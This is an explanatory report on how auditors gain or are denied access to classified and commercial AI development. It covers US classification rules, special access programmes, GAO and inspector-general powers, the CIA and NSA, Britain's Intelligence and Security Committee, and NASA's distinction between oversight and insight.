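# Auditing Classified AI Development When the Audited Party Controls Access

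## Who decides what an auditor of secret work may see

An audit is an examination of an organisation's work by people who did not do the work and who report on it to somebody else, such as a legislature, a board of directors or the public. The organisation being examined, called the audited party, may be a government agency, a programme office within one, or a company. Auditors normally expect to see any records they need, but auditors of secret work see only what somebody has agreed to show them. In the United States, the person who decides usually works for the audited party.

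### Classification and need-to-know

US officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do. The White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) governs this process, and the Pentagon's current secrecy rules are based on it. An official marks information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. The order therefore does not cover research, however dangerous, that a private company does on its own account and keeps to itself.

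A clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to hold secrets up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which the White House defines as a determination "within the executive branch" that he or she requires specific information for a lawful and authorised government task. Auditing is such a task, so a cleared auditor can qualify. But an official in the branch under audit makes that decision, even if the auditor works for Congress and is certain that a test log is essential to the audit.

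Some secrets are further restricted by special access programmes, which are classified programmes with tighter entry rules than their classification level alone would require. Unless the President authorises someone else, only six office-holders (among them the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence) or their principal deputies may create one. They may do so only if a statute requires it or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules would not protect it. At the Pentagon, these programmes are nested, and a person with access to one ordinarily has access to everything beneath it, though the director of the department's special access office can make exceptions. An auditor admitted at the top may therefore have no easy way to tell whether a compartment has been withheld.

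The Pentagon acknowledges some special access programmes and keeps the existence of others secret. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may designate a few of the secret ones as "waived", on the ground that the usual reports to Congress would harm national security. The details then go only to the chair and ranking minority member of each congressional defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that has followed government secrecy, put the number at eight legislators. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees may now also have access to waived programmes within their remit, as may the committees' staff directors and one security manager. Anyone else in Congress needs the approval of the Secretary or Deputy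 Secretary of Defense. Legislators without access have probably never heard of the programme, so they are in no position to ask for an audit.

### Three decisions

Access involves three decisions: whom to clear, whom to read in, and what an auditor may copy or publish. Reading someone in means formally admitting them, once cleared, to a particular secret programme.

The owner of a secret has less control over clearance than over the other conditions of access. Under the executive order, an agency head or a delegate must find the candidate eligible, but that agency need not be the one that owns the secret. Special access programmes add their own checks. The Department of Defense requires a current Secret or Top Secret clearance, an acceptable background investigation or enrolment in continuous vetting, and a signed programme-specific agreement. Candidates must also accept that they may face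 a random polygraph examination.

The department whose work an auditor wants to examine has almost complete control over whether the auditor is read in. Outsiders cannot apply. Someone already in the programme has to nominate the candidate and make a recommendation on the candidate's need-to-know and likely contribution, and a designated official in the department then decides. For the Pentagon's own staff and contractors, that official can be as junior as the programme's manager. For someone from another executive agency, Congress or the courts, the official is either the Deputy Secretary of Defense or the director of the special access office, who reports to the Deputy Secretary.

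The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) treats contributing to a programme's oversight as just as valid a reason for admission as contributing to its execution. It also requires those officials to limit access strictly to the minimum number of people necessary. For contract audits, the special access office runs a separate process that gives auditors the information their duties require while keeping detailed briefings to a minimum. That is enough for an accountant to check invoices, but someone judging whether a weapon works or an AI system is safe would need to see much more.

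These limits apply even to the Information Security Oversight Office, the unit of the National Archives that oversees how agencies apply the executive order on classification. For a special access programme, an agency head may limit the office's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone. If an agency thinks that showing the office a category of information would pose an exceptional risk, it recommends that the President refuse access, and the office cannot see the information while it waits for the President's response.

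Nobody may take classified information off official premises without authorisation. An agency may generally share another agency's secret with people who qualify, unless the originating agency has marked it as needing prior consent. Anyone who quotes or summarises classified material must carry its markings over into the new document, so an audit report that draws on secret records becomes secret too. The official who imposed the markings can normally lift them, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or others to whom the agency has delegated the power. Using only unclassified material does not always keep a report unclassified, because officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

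Rules on physical custody can be as strict as the rules on publication. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.07* (2010), which the department replaced in 2024, required all material on waived programmes that went to Congress to stay in the department's custody, and nobody could store a copy elsewhere without approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. An auditor who may read a document but not keep it must work from memory or from notes that the owner also controls.

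### Why the owner decides, and what is wrong with that

People who hold secrets first consider how many others can read them. Classification exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, to reduce the chance that an unauthorised person or a foreign state will obtain government information and use it to do harm. Every new reader raises that chance. Suppose each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of leaking during the life of a programme. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for 50 readers and 18 per cent for 200. Adding five auditors to the 200 would raise it by roughly 0.4 of a percentage point. A programme manager can object to that increase without distrusting any of the five, on the grounds that nobody can recall a leaked design, while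 an official can reverse a mistaken refusal next month.

Holders of secrets also claim to understand best the harm that disclosure would do. A figure in a radar specification may look harmless to an outsider, while the engineer who chose it knows that an enemy pilot could use it to work out how close he can fly. The claim has some merit, and the executive order gives it weight by requiring an official responsible for the information, or the senior official who runs the agency's classification system, to personally approve the guides staff use to decide what to classify.

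Dodd (2026), in *Golden Dome for America*, argues for keeping details of a planned US missile-defence system secret. He thinks that disclosing how the system works would help China and Russia to blunt it, while secrecy forces them to spend more on planning around it. He accepts that Congress must hold the programme to account, and points out that its director has briefed members in classified settings, which he calls "informed insight". However candid those briefings are, the director chooses what to include. Dodd's argument is strongest against demands for public disclosure, which are its target. It is weaker against a cleared auditor, who publishes nothing classified without permission.

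The objection to this is that the official who understands the harm also stands to gain when failure stays hidden. If no outsider can examine a late or faulty programme, its budget and its managers' careers are safer. The White House order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, so its drafters evidently saw this as a real risk. But the ban is hard for an excluded auditor to enforce. People who lawfully hold a piece of information may challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but an auditor whom the owner has kept out does not hold the information and so has no standing to bring a challenge.

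It is hard to say how often officials give in to the temptation. The best-known review of the Pentagon's secret acquisition programmes comes from Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The public has only an unclassified summary of the classified report, GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992). From the mid-1980s, members of Congress had complained repeatedly that the Pentagon refused them information they needed for oversight. GAO found that the department monitored its special access programmes less well than its other programmes, and that contracting controls and record-keeping were weak. Managers often did not strictly follow acquisition regulations because it was unclear whether the regulations applied to them. Yet cost increases, delays and performance problems were similar in secret and ordinary programmes. By 1992, after pressure from Congress and others, the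 department had centralised its oversight and, in GAO's judgment, was giving Congress adequate information. The findings support the view that supervision weakens when outsiders' access is restricted, but they are more than thirty years old and do not establish that secret programmes fail more often or that anyone used secrecy to cover a failure.

Much of the dispute over access comes from treating two judgments as one. The first is how much harm a disclosure would do, which the information's owner probably knows best. The second is how badly the audit needs the item. The auditor knows more about this, having planned the audit, and the owner has an interest in the answer. The need-to-know rule gives both judgments to the owner's side. Someone could accept everything the owners say about leaks and still consider this a mistake.

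### Three settings for an audit of AI

How far these rules reach into an audit of AI depends on whose secret it is.

An agency that runs its own classified AI programme is both the audited party and the owner of the secret, and the rules above apply to it in full. The Pentagon is the largest available example. It has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on a GAO review of October 2026. GAO examined ten of them, or at most one in thirty. The total may be incomplete, because GAO found in 2022 that an earlier count, the Pentagon's baseline inventory of AI activities, excluded the classified ones.

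Agencies already use AI to enhance weapon systems, among other things, and GAO observed in a review of federal purchasing that they often buy AI from companies. When a company builds AI for a classified customer, the company may be the audited party while the government owns the secret. The company's staff can see special access material only as their contract allows. The Department of Defense also bars contractors from giving any of that material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the director of its special access office. An auditor can therefore be refused access that the company has no power to grant, which may help a company that has something of its own to hide. The company will usually also have commercial secrets in the same product, which it can share or withhold as it chooses, subject to its contract.

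The last setting is a company whose secrecy is only commercial. Most work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, takes place in companies that also sell to the public. Much of what they guard is trade secrets, such as training methods, unpublished test results, and weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Auditors don't need a government clearance to see any of this, but the company still decides by contract who gets access, which systems they may examine and what they may publish. If the company adapts a model for a classified customer, an auditor needs permission from both the company and the government to follow the model from commercial to classified use.

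Even the federal government largely depends on developers' consent to examine commercial models. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a presidential order, issued in June, that told agencies to draw up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models for cybersecurity risks. Developers who take part give the government access 30 days before they release a model to any other organisation. Nobody may use the order to make this pre-release clearance compulsory. The order also tells agencies to create a classified government benchmarking process that determines which models are capable enough for review. A developer whose staff hold no security clearances may never learn exactly why its model qualified.

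## Reading the legal right of access and its exceptions

Laws on auditors' access usually begin with a broad right and then list exceptions to it. How much of the right remains depends on who may refuse access, on what grounds, whether the refusal must be in writing, and who is told about it. A minister who may refuse only for a listed reason, and must then explain the refusal to a legislature, will be careful about refusing. Even a law that entitles auditors to "all records" does little to deter an official who may refuse orally, for any reason, without telling anyone else.

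Some exceptions remove the auditor's right to a record, while others leave the right in place but stop the auditor from enforcing it in court. In the second case, an agency may still comply, and Congress may still press it to do so. Much of the argument over access to American intelligence agencies depends on this distinction.

### GAO's general right

The U.S. Code requires the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to audit every agency's financial transactions unless a law specifically provides otherwise. GAO also evaluates the results of government programmes, on its own initiative or at the request of Congress. Under section 716 of title 31, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, each agency must give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances, and GAO may inspect records to get it. The section contains no general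 exception for classified records. GAO must keep each record as confidential as the agency head has to, and its staff face the same penalties for a leak as the agency's staff. In 2017 Congress added a sentence authorising the Comptroller General to obtain whatever records the job requires, including by going to court.

The rules for refusing access to ordinary records are fairly strict. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General may write to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond and must describe the record and explain why it is being withheld. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President and Congress, among others, and may later sue. However, the statute does not require anyone to give GAO a written reason before that formal letter is sent, and it does not define "reasonable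 time".

GAO may not sue to obtain three kinds of records. The first is records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to the Comptroller General. The second is certain internal deliberations and law enforcement papers, if the President or the budget director certifies that disclosure could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the government's operations. Neither official may delegate that decision, and the certificate must go to both GAO and Congress with a complete explanation. The third is records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which require no certificate or explanation.

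The exception that matters most to auditors of secret work therefore requires the least paperwork. An official need only show that an intelligence file relates to a designated activity to keep it out of court, but must persuade the President or the budget director to sign a full justification to do the same for an awkward memo.

Hinton (2001), in *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, told two House subcommittees on GAO's behalf that the exceptions limit GAO's power to compel production but leave its basic right of access intact. If that is correct, GAO loses only its ability to go to court over an intelligence file, and the Comptroller General can still send the formal letter requesting it, expect a written reason for a refusal, and report the refusal to Congress.

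The bar covers only intelligence, so a classified programme to build an AI system for aiming a gun would not fall under it merely because the programme is secret. GAO's access to records held by the company building the system is less certain. The Comptroller General may subpoena records held outside the government, but only those to which GAO already has access by law or by the holder's agreement, and the bars on suing also apply to subpoenas.

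### The CIA and the National Security Agency

The CIA benefits from both kinds of exception. It pays for confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes from "unvouchered" accounts, for which the Director's certificate is the only accounting. Agencies' duty to inform GAO does not cover this money, so GAO has no right of access to enforce. The congressional intelligence committees may review the spending instead. According to Hinton, these accounts make up only part of the CIA's funding, and the CIA's founding statute specifically exempts nothing else from GAO's access.

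GAO has a right to the rest of the CIA's records but mostly cannot enforce it in court, and its access has depended on the CIA's cooperation. After the National Security Act of 1947 set up the agency, GAO audited its ordinary, vouchered payments. In the late 1950s GAO proposed to examine whether the CIA's programmes were efficient and effective as well. The CIA Director agreed but limited what the auditors could see, and GAO accepted those limits in October 1959. By May 1961 the Comptroller General had concluded that the access was too limited for comprehensive reviews and announced plans to stop. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed in July 1962 that GAO should withdraw if it could not get enough information. GAO then gave up all its CIA audits, including the financial ones.

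Later attempts to bring GAO back failed. Senator John Glenn introduced a bill in 1987 to clarify GAO's authority, but it did not become law. In 1994 the CIA Director sought to further limit GAO's work on intelligence programmes, including those at the Pentagon. The two sides then negotiated but could not agree on a written agreement. By 2001 GAO had stopped pressing for wider access, partly because hardly anyone in Congress was asking for the work.

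Hinton gave examples of what the CIA still provided and what it withheld. When GAO asked for an assessment of chemical and biological threats overseas, the CIA arranged a meeting within two weeks and followed up in writing. When GAO examined the treatment of the CIA's own staff, officials let auditors read personnel regulations and take notes but would not show them the files on individual disciplinary actions. For a review of missile-threat estimates, the CIA refused to meet GAO, and officials at three other departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either. The CIA also declined to show GAO the forms recording that personnel had the right clearances.

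By GAO's account, access depended on whether the CIA thought GAO was overseeing it. Many of GAO's staff had the clearances they needed, and Hinton said the refusals were unrelated to how highly the material was classified, so secrecy alone does not explain this pattern. GAO was a party to the dispute, but its account fits the examples, since a threat assessment is presumably at least as sensitive as a clearance form.

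The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, treated GAO differently under the same statute. Its director, Lew Allen, told a Senate committee in 1975 that GAO had kept resident auditors at the agency since 1955. GAO had obtained clearances for more auditors in 1973 and was starting a classified review of the agency's data processing. GAO still had an office there when Akaka (2006) quoted Allen's testimony to the Senate in *Statement on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also gave GAO full access to their disciplinary files in the staffing review for which the CIA refused to open its own.

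In a 1994 memorandum quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*, the CIA's Stanley Moskowitz wrote that defence intelligence agencies did not take the CIA's "hard line" and generally tried to cooperate. This evidence suggests that auditors can work inside a highly secret agency for decades, and that the bar on suing does not by itself keep GAO out. It does not establish how much the NSA's resident auditors saw or whether they found anything important.

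### Are the intelligence committees the only channel?

The law requires the President to keep the House and Senate select committees on intelligence "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The CIA has long argued that Congress meant these committees to be its only means of overseeing the agency, which would rule out oversight by GAO.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal opinions, adopted a version of this in 1988. Its opinion concerned a GAO inquiry into whether American policymakers took enough account of information about crimes by senior foreign officials. McClanahan (2022) quotes the opinion at length in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*. The office reasoned that GAO may evaluate programmes the government carries out "under existing law", whereas the Constitution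 makes foreign policy the President's responsibility. It added that by creating a reporting system for the intelligence committees, Congress had made them the only means by which it could obtain confidential intelligence information.

GAO rejected the claim of exclusivity. Gene Dodaro, then acting Comptroller General, wrote in 2010 that neither the wording nor the legislative history of the reporting law supported it. Hinton had made a more modest claim in 2001. He accepted the committees' role and the need to protect sources and methods, but said GAO's authority was broad enough to cover the management and administrative functions the CIA shares with every other agency.

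GAO's reading of the text is stronger. A rule that GAO may not sue over intelligence records would have little purpose if GAO had no right to those records. According to a Congressional Research Service memorandum that Akaka put on the record, the House and Senate resolutions that set up the intelligence committees also preserve other committees' authority to obtain intelligence products relevant to their own work. The resolutions do not mention GAO, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single channel for intelligence oversight. The Justice Department's point about foreign policy is more persuasive, though it would not protect a payroll system or a procurement contract from audit.

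GAO has the better argument, but it has not gained much access. It cannot sue over records of designated intelligence activities, so it cannot readily get a judge to settle the question, and agencies can act on their own reading of the law. In 2006, for example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, declined GAO's request to comment on a report about how agencies share terrorism-related and sensitive but unclassified information. The office said that reviewing intelligence activities was "beyond GAO's purview". According to *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2006), GAO said the same year that it would do no work directly on intelligence unless one of the intelligence committees requested it. GAO maintained that it had the authority to do such work but lacked the agencies' cooperation.

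In 2010, Congress tried to settle the matter with an amendment to that year's intelligence bill that would have reaffirmed GAO's authority, but the White House threatened a veto. The enacted law instead required the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the agencies concerned, to set the terms of GAO's access in a directive. Under the resulting Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued in 2011, agencies generally may not give GAO information within the intelligence committees' remit to support an audit of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities". These include collection operations, analysis, counterintelligence and funding. Agencies may answer other requests case by case.

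McClanahan, who directs a public interest law firm specialising in national security, overstated the restriction when he told the subcommittee that it left GAO "basically nothing". It applies to audits of core intelligence work, and Dodaro testified in 2018 that GAO had been able to examine facilities and contract management in recent years. But core intelligence work includes most of what an auditor of classified AI would want to see. For example, an AI model that sorts intercepted messages is an analytical technique, so the directive would shield it even from an auditor with every necessary clearance.

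The CIA's regulation of October 2011 adds covert action and intelligence sources and methods to the subjects protected by the directive it implements. The regulation also covers requests that GAO makes on behalf of an intelligence committee. For these requests, the CIA withholds the protected material from GAO, tells GAO that it is doing so, and sends the material directly to the committee, which then lacks the help of the auditors it had asked to examine it. McClanahan noted that GAO had more staff cleared for the most sensitive intelligence than the two committees had staff in total. A committee that receives a technical file this way may have nobody free to analyse it.

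### The Pentagon's rules for GAO

The Pentagon's own instructions allow more access. Under the Department of Defense's *Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Comptroller General Requests for Access to Records* (2009), last amended in 2018, officials must give GAO full access to all records that are not legally exempt. GAO cannot compel them to hand over foreign intelligence, but they may not refuse it "categorically" and must consider each denial carefully. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* (2009) called this the first explicit statement that officials may grant GAO's requests for intelligence. It also reported that about 1,000 GAO analysts held top secret clearances and that 73 of them were cleared for intelligence information.

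Under the instruction, the head of the component that holds an intelligence record, such as a military department or defence agency, decides whether it is exempt, and the component's chief legal officer must review any proposed denial. Staff must keep detailed records of denials and look for an alternative that GAO can accept. After a final denial, they must tell the Secretary of Defense or the relevant military secretary and give the reason. No comparable rule requires them to tell Congress, so unless GAO complains, the people who learn of a refusal are GAO and the refusing official's superiors.

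Requests for operational plans and information about future military operations follow a separate procedure. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy decides on a request within 21 days of receipt. GAO may appeal a refusal to the Under Secretary, who must act within 14 days and explain any further refusal. This appeal is better than none, but it is hardly independent because the Under Secretary heads the office that refused the request.

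The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined how the department handles such requests. GAO carried out or had under way 741 reviews of the department from October 2021 to August 2024. It was generally satisfied with the department's responses but named five reviews in which it had struggled to get records. The inspector general examined three of the five and found that GAO had waited 10 to 23 months for highly sensitive material.

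When GAO reviewed how the Pentagon applies the law of war, the first officer handling its request for an operational plan did not start the approval process for five months. A second officer needed another month to work out how to start it. The policy office then took six months to make a decision that was due in 21 days. When GAO reviewed new Army and Marine Corps units, policy staff turned down a request without using the formal approval process, and the officer responsible did not know how to start it.

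GAO chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they do not represent its usual experience. But they show that a rule about written refusals offers little protection when officials neither agree nor formally refuse. The Comptroller General never sent the formal letter that would have started the statutory 20-day period in any of the three cases. The inspector general recommended that the policy office set out the steps for approving such requests, and the Under Secretary had not responded when the report came out.

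Special access programmes have their own rule. A Federation of American Scientists article welcomed the Pentagon's 2010 directive because it provided for GAO access, which the previous version had not mentioned. GAO staff were to get access if they had the right clearance and the director of the Pentagon's special access office agreed, after consulting the senior members of a defence or intelligence committee. The director worked for the department under audit, and the clause gave no grounds on which the director had to agree or could refuse, although the word "shall" in the directive made access sound like an entitlement.

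The Department of Defense replaced that directive in September 2024, and the new one has no clause on GAO. The rule is now in the companion instruction on managing special access programmes. Under it, the department officials who decide on access for Congress "may grant" access to eligible GAO staff for specific projects. Before admitting GAO staff, the director of the special access office must consult the chairs and ranking members of the defence committees, unless legislation already gives GAO a task involving special access programmes. The clause no longer includes the intelligence committees.

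In practice the change may be small, because GAO needed the director's agreement under the old rule too. But the new wording removes any suggestion that GAO is entitled to access. The director must now consult the committees before granting access, but can refuse without consulting anyone, putting the refusal in writing, or giving a reason. If a committee leader objects to admitting a member of Congress from outside the defence and intelligence committees, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide the matter, but the clause gives GAO no similar way to take a refusal to them.

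GAO does not depend entirely on this instruction, because a department's instruction cannot repeal a statute. The Comptroller General could still use section 716 to demand a record from a special access programme, and could sue if the programme concerned weapons rather than intelligence and no other bar applied. GAO would first need to know that the record existed. Congress can also write an audit into law, which removes the consultation, though the instruction still uses the permissive "may".

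### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits a department from inside it and has closer access than GAO. The Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) entitles the inspector general's staff to timely access to all relevant records available to the department, whatever their classification, and to copies of them. This includes privileged material that the department holds. Apart from statutory limits, only the Secretary of Defense may refuse access.

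The Inspector General Act allows the Secretary to prohibit an audit or investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations related to national security, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary must find that the prohibition is necessary to preserve national security interests. This power is broader than refusing a single file, since it can stop an audit before it starts or while it is under way.

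It is also much more visible. If the Secretary uses it, the inspector general must notify congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013), which discusses an earlier version of the Pentagon's instruction, emphasised that no lower official could block access and that the Secretary had to justify doing so to Congress. The current version also sets deadlines for the earlier stages. A component head who objects to a request must tell the inspector general in writing within 15 working days, and the inspector general's office must pass the objection to the Secretary within 15 more. If both meet these deadlines, the dispute reaches the Secretary in about six weeks.

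The inspector general's staff must apply to the special access office before they see records from a special access programme, and components have to grant requests only from staff who are eligible under security policy. A dispute over an auditor's eligibility could therefore delay an audit without the Secretary formally refusing access, and so without a report to Congress.

The CIA's inspector general, whose office dates from 1989, faces a similar limit. The CIA Director may prohibit an audit, inspection or investigation after determining that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The Director must send the intelligence committees a statement of the reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments. Fewer committees receive this explanation than after a Pentagon veto, but they receive it sooner and can read both sides.

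Inspectors general are less independent than GAO, since each reports to the head of the organisation under audit. But each of these vetoes belongs to one named person, who must account for using it. GAO's auditors are in a weaker position despite their independence, because many more officials can turn them away and few of those officials have to explain themselves to Congress.

### The United Kingdom

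Britain leaves much of this work to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which is made up of legislators from both houses rather than professional auditors. The Justice and Security Act 2013 governs what the committee may see. If it asks MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for information, the head of the agency cannot refuse on their own authority, and must either provide the information or tell the committee that the Secretary of State has decided to withhold it. For information held by a government department, the relevant minister decides whether to withhold it.

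A minister may withhold information on either of two grounds. The first is that the information is "sensitive" and the minister believes national security requires keeping it from the committee. Sensitive information includes details of sources, methods and particular operations, and material from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure. The second ground covers anything the minister would think it proper to keep from an ordinary select committee of the House of Commons, whether or not it concerns national security. Since ministers have wide discretion over what they show select committees, this ground could cover a good deal of information that is merely embarrassing.

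The committee learns that a minister has refused, but the Act does not require the minister to give it reasons or to notify Parliament. The committee can raise the refusal in its own reports. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister may have passages removed from those reports if they would harm the agencies' work, but the published version must state whether anything was removed for that reason. Readers can therefore tell when material is missing, which is more than most rules on special access programmes provide.

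The committee has recently complained about its remit and resources as well as about particular documents. In its annual report for 2022–23, it objected that intelligence work had moved into departments outside its agreed remit and that the government would not update the memorandum of understanding that defines that remit. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, complained that the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees, controlled the committee's staff and resources. A body with a sound right to request documents may still lack the staff to read them.

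### The rules compared

| Auditor and material | Who may refuse | On what grounds | Must the refusal be in writing? | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO: ordinary agency records | Agency head | The agency must give its reason; GAO can sue unless a bar applies | Yes, once the Comptroller General writes formally | GAO, and Congress if the Comptroller General reports it |
| GAO: foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Agency head | GAO cannot sue; Directive 114 generally shields core intelligence work | Yes, on GAO's reading, after a formal letter | GAO, and Congress if the Comptroller General reports it |
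| GAO: CIA unvouchered accounts | No refusal needed, as GAO has no right of access | Confidential, extraordinary or emergency spending | No | Intelligence committees may review the spending |
| GAO: Pentagon operational plans | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Protection of plans and future operations | Staff must record denials and explain a failed appeal | GAO and the Secretary of Defense or a military secretary |
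| GAO: entry to special access programmes | Deputy Secretary of Defense or special access director | None listed for refusing GAO | No | Nobody outside the department, apart from GAO |
| Pentagon inspector general | Secretary of Defense | Listed national security matters | Yes | Congressional committees, within 30 days, with reasons to follow |
| CIA inspector general | CIA Director | Vital national security interests | Yes | Intelligence committees, within seven days |
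| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Secretary of State or other minister | Sensitive information, or anything properly kept from a select committee | The Act does not require it | The committee |

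## From statutory oversight to insight

An auditor with every clearance and a firm legal right to records may still be unable to change anything in the programme under audit. Much depends on what the audited party must do when the auditor objects. NASA, which buys most of its spacecraft from private companies, distinguishes "oversight" of its suppliers from "insight" into their work, and the same distinction helps describe what can happen to auditors of secret programmes.

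### Two terms from NASA

NASA's quality-assurance standards define oversight as supervision in which the agency keeps the right to concur or not concur with a supplier's decisions. If NASA does not concur, the supplier must resolve the disagreement before going ahead. Under insight, NASA monitors the measures it has asked for and the milestones in the contract, but the supplier does not need its agreement to proceed. Either can be light or intensive. Insight ranges from reading quarterly reports to carrying out surveys and reviews, and oversight ranges from concurring at a few major design reviews to taking part in the supplier's decisions every day. An engineer with intensive insight may know far more about a spacecraft than a colleague with light oversight but, unlike the colleague, cannot delay it by refusing to concur.

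NASA's contracts can combine insight and oversight. When Boeing and SpaceX built capsules to take astronauts to the International Space Station, NASA had insight into much of the design and testing and kept the authority to certify each capsule for its crews.

A customer can have good reasons to settle for insight. Watching a supplier costs less than approving its decisions, and a supplier that makes its own decisions cannot later blame the customer for approving them. But the customer may gradually lose the ability to judge what it sees. NASA moved from oversight towards insight in the 1990s, when a contractor took over the daily running of the space shuttle. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia concluded that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had deprived NASA of much of the experience on which safety oversight depended.

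Anyone who moves from oversight to insight can lose the powers to compel records, block a decision, choose what to examine, and report independently. An observer who cannot compel records sees only what the host hands over and may never learn what else exists. An observer who cannot block a decision can only advise against it. If the host chooses the subject, the observer can spend a year examining only the parts of a programme that work. If the findings go only to the managers under examination, nobody else learns about the problems the observer found.

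Statutory auditors seldom have all four powers. GAO can demand records, choose many of its subjects and publish its findings, but it cannot stop an agency from acting. The law usually gives auditors no veto but lets them take objections to someone outside the programme, such as a minister or a committee of Congress.

No published document from 2025 or 2026 appears to show the Pentagon granting "insight" in place of oversight of a classified programme. The term comes from NASA. In the two American cases that fit it best, the overseers kept their titles and most of their legal duties, but officials narrowed what the overseers could do in practice.

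### The Energy Department's Order 140.1

The US Department of Energy regulates the safety of its own nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to give the department independent advice. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its influence therefore depends on what its staff can see. The law originally required the Secretary to give the board "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information the board considered necessary.

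In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, an internal directive on how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. The statute did not change, but the department interpreted it narrowly. The order defined the public, whose safety was the board's concern, as people outside a site's boundaries, excluding the workers inside. It let the department exempt facilities that the department itself had placed in lower hazard categories. It also let staff withhold drafts and other papers written before a decision.

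The restriction on drafts brought the board closer to insight in NASA's sense. A safety adviser who sees a hazard analysis while engineers are still arguing over it can affect the result, but one who receives only the final version can do little except criticise what the department has already decided.

The department presented the order as an update to an old manual, meant to clarify who was responsible for what. The board objected that the order conflicted with the statute, and held public hearings on it. The board had the better legal argument, since an internal order cannot override an act of Congress. But a plant manager asked for a document is likely to check the department's order first, and a contractor has little reason to defy the department, its customer, on the board's behalf.

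Congress responded in December 2019 by amending the law to entitle the board to "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the department had given a facility, and to specify that the board's concern with safety included employees and contractors on site. The department revised its order in 2020, but the two sides still disagreed about access to drafts. GAO recommended a written agreement, which the two sides signed in February 2022. The board had waited about 19 months for the new law and almost four years for the agreement.

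The board had some advantages that an auditor of a secret programme would lack. The department published its order, so the board could see exactly what access it stood to lose, and it could complain in public hearings where people living near the plants also spoke. If a special access programme narrowed an auditor's access in the same way, few people outside the programme would be able to read the new rule.

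### What the law gives the Pentagon test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), or Pentagon test office, has stronger powers than the safety board. Congress created it in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, the reasons included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The military services have their own test teams, and Congress wanted somebody outside the services to judge whether those teams were testing weapons properly and whether the weapons worked.

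The office's founding statute, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* in the U.S. Code, defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President may dismiss the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Since 1994, the Director has been able to take concerns directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval.

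The Director's rights of access are unusually broad. Each military department must promptly report the results of its operational tests, and the Director may send observers to watch both the preparations and the tests. The U.S. Code also entitles the Director to all records and data in the department "that the Director considers necessary" for the job. Under the need-to-know rule, the owner of a secret normally decides who needs access to it. This clause lets the Director decide instead, although the Director's staff still have to be cleared and read in.

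A legal right to data does not ensure that it arrives on time. DOT&E's memo *Timely Provision of Test Data* (2010) reminded colleagues of the access clause and said that independent assessment required raw data as well as processed data. Raw data matter because whoever processes test results decides, for example, which shots to exclude as invalid. DOT&E probably wrote the memo because some people were not sending data promptly.

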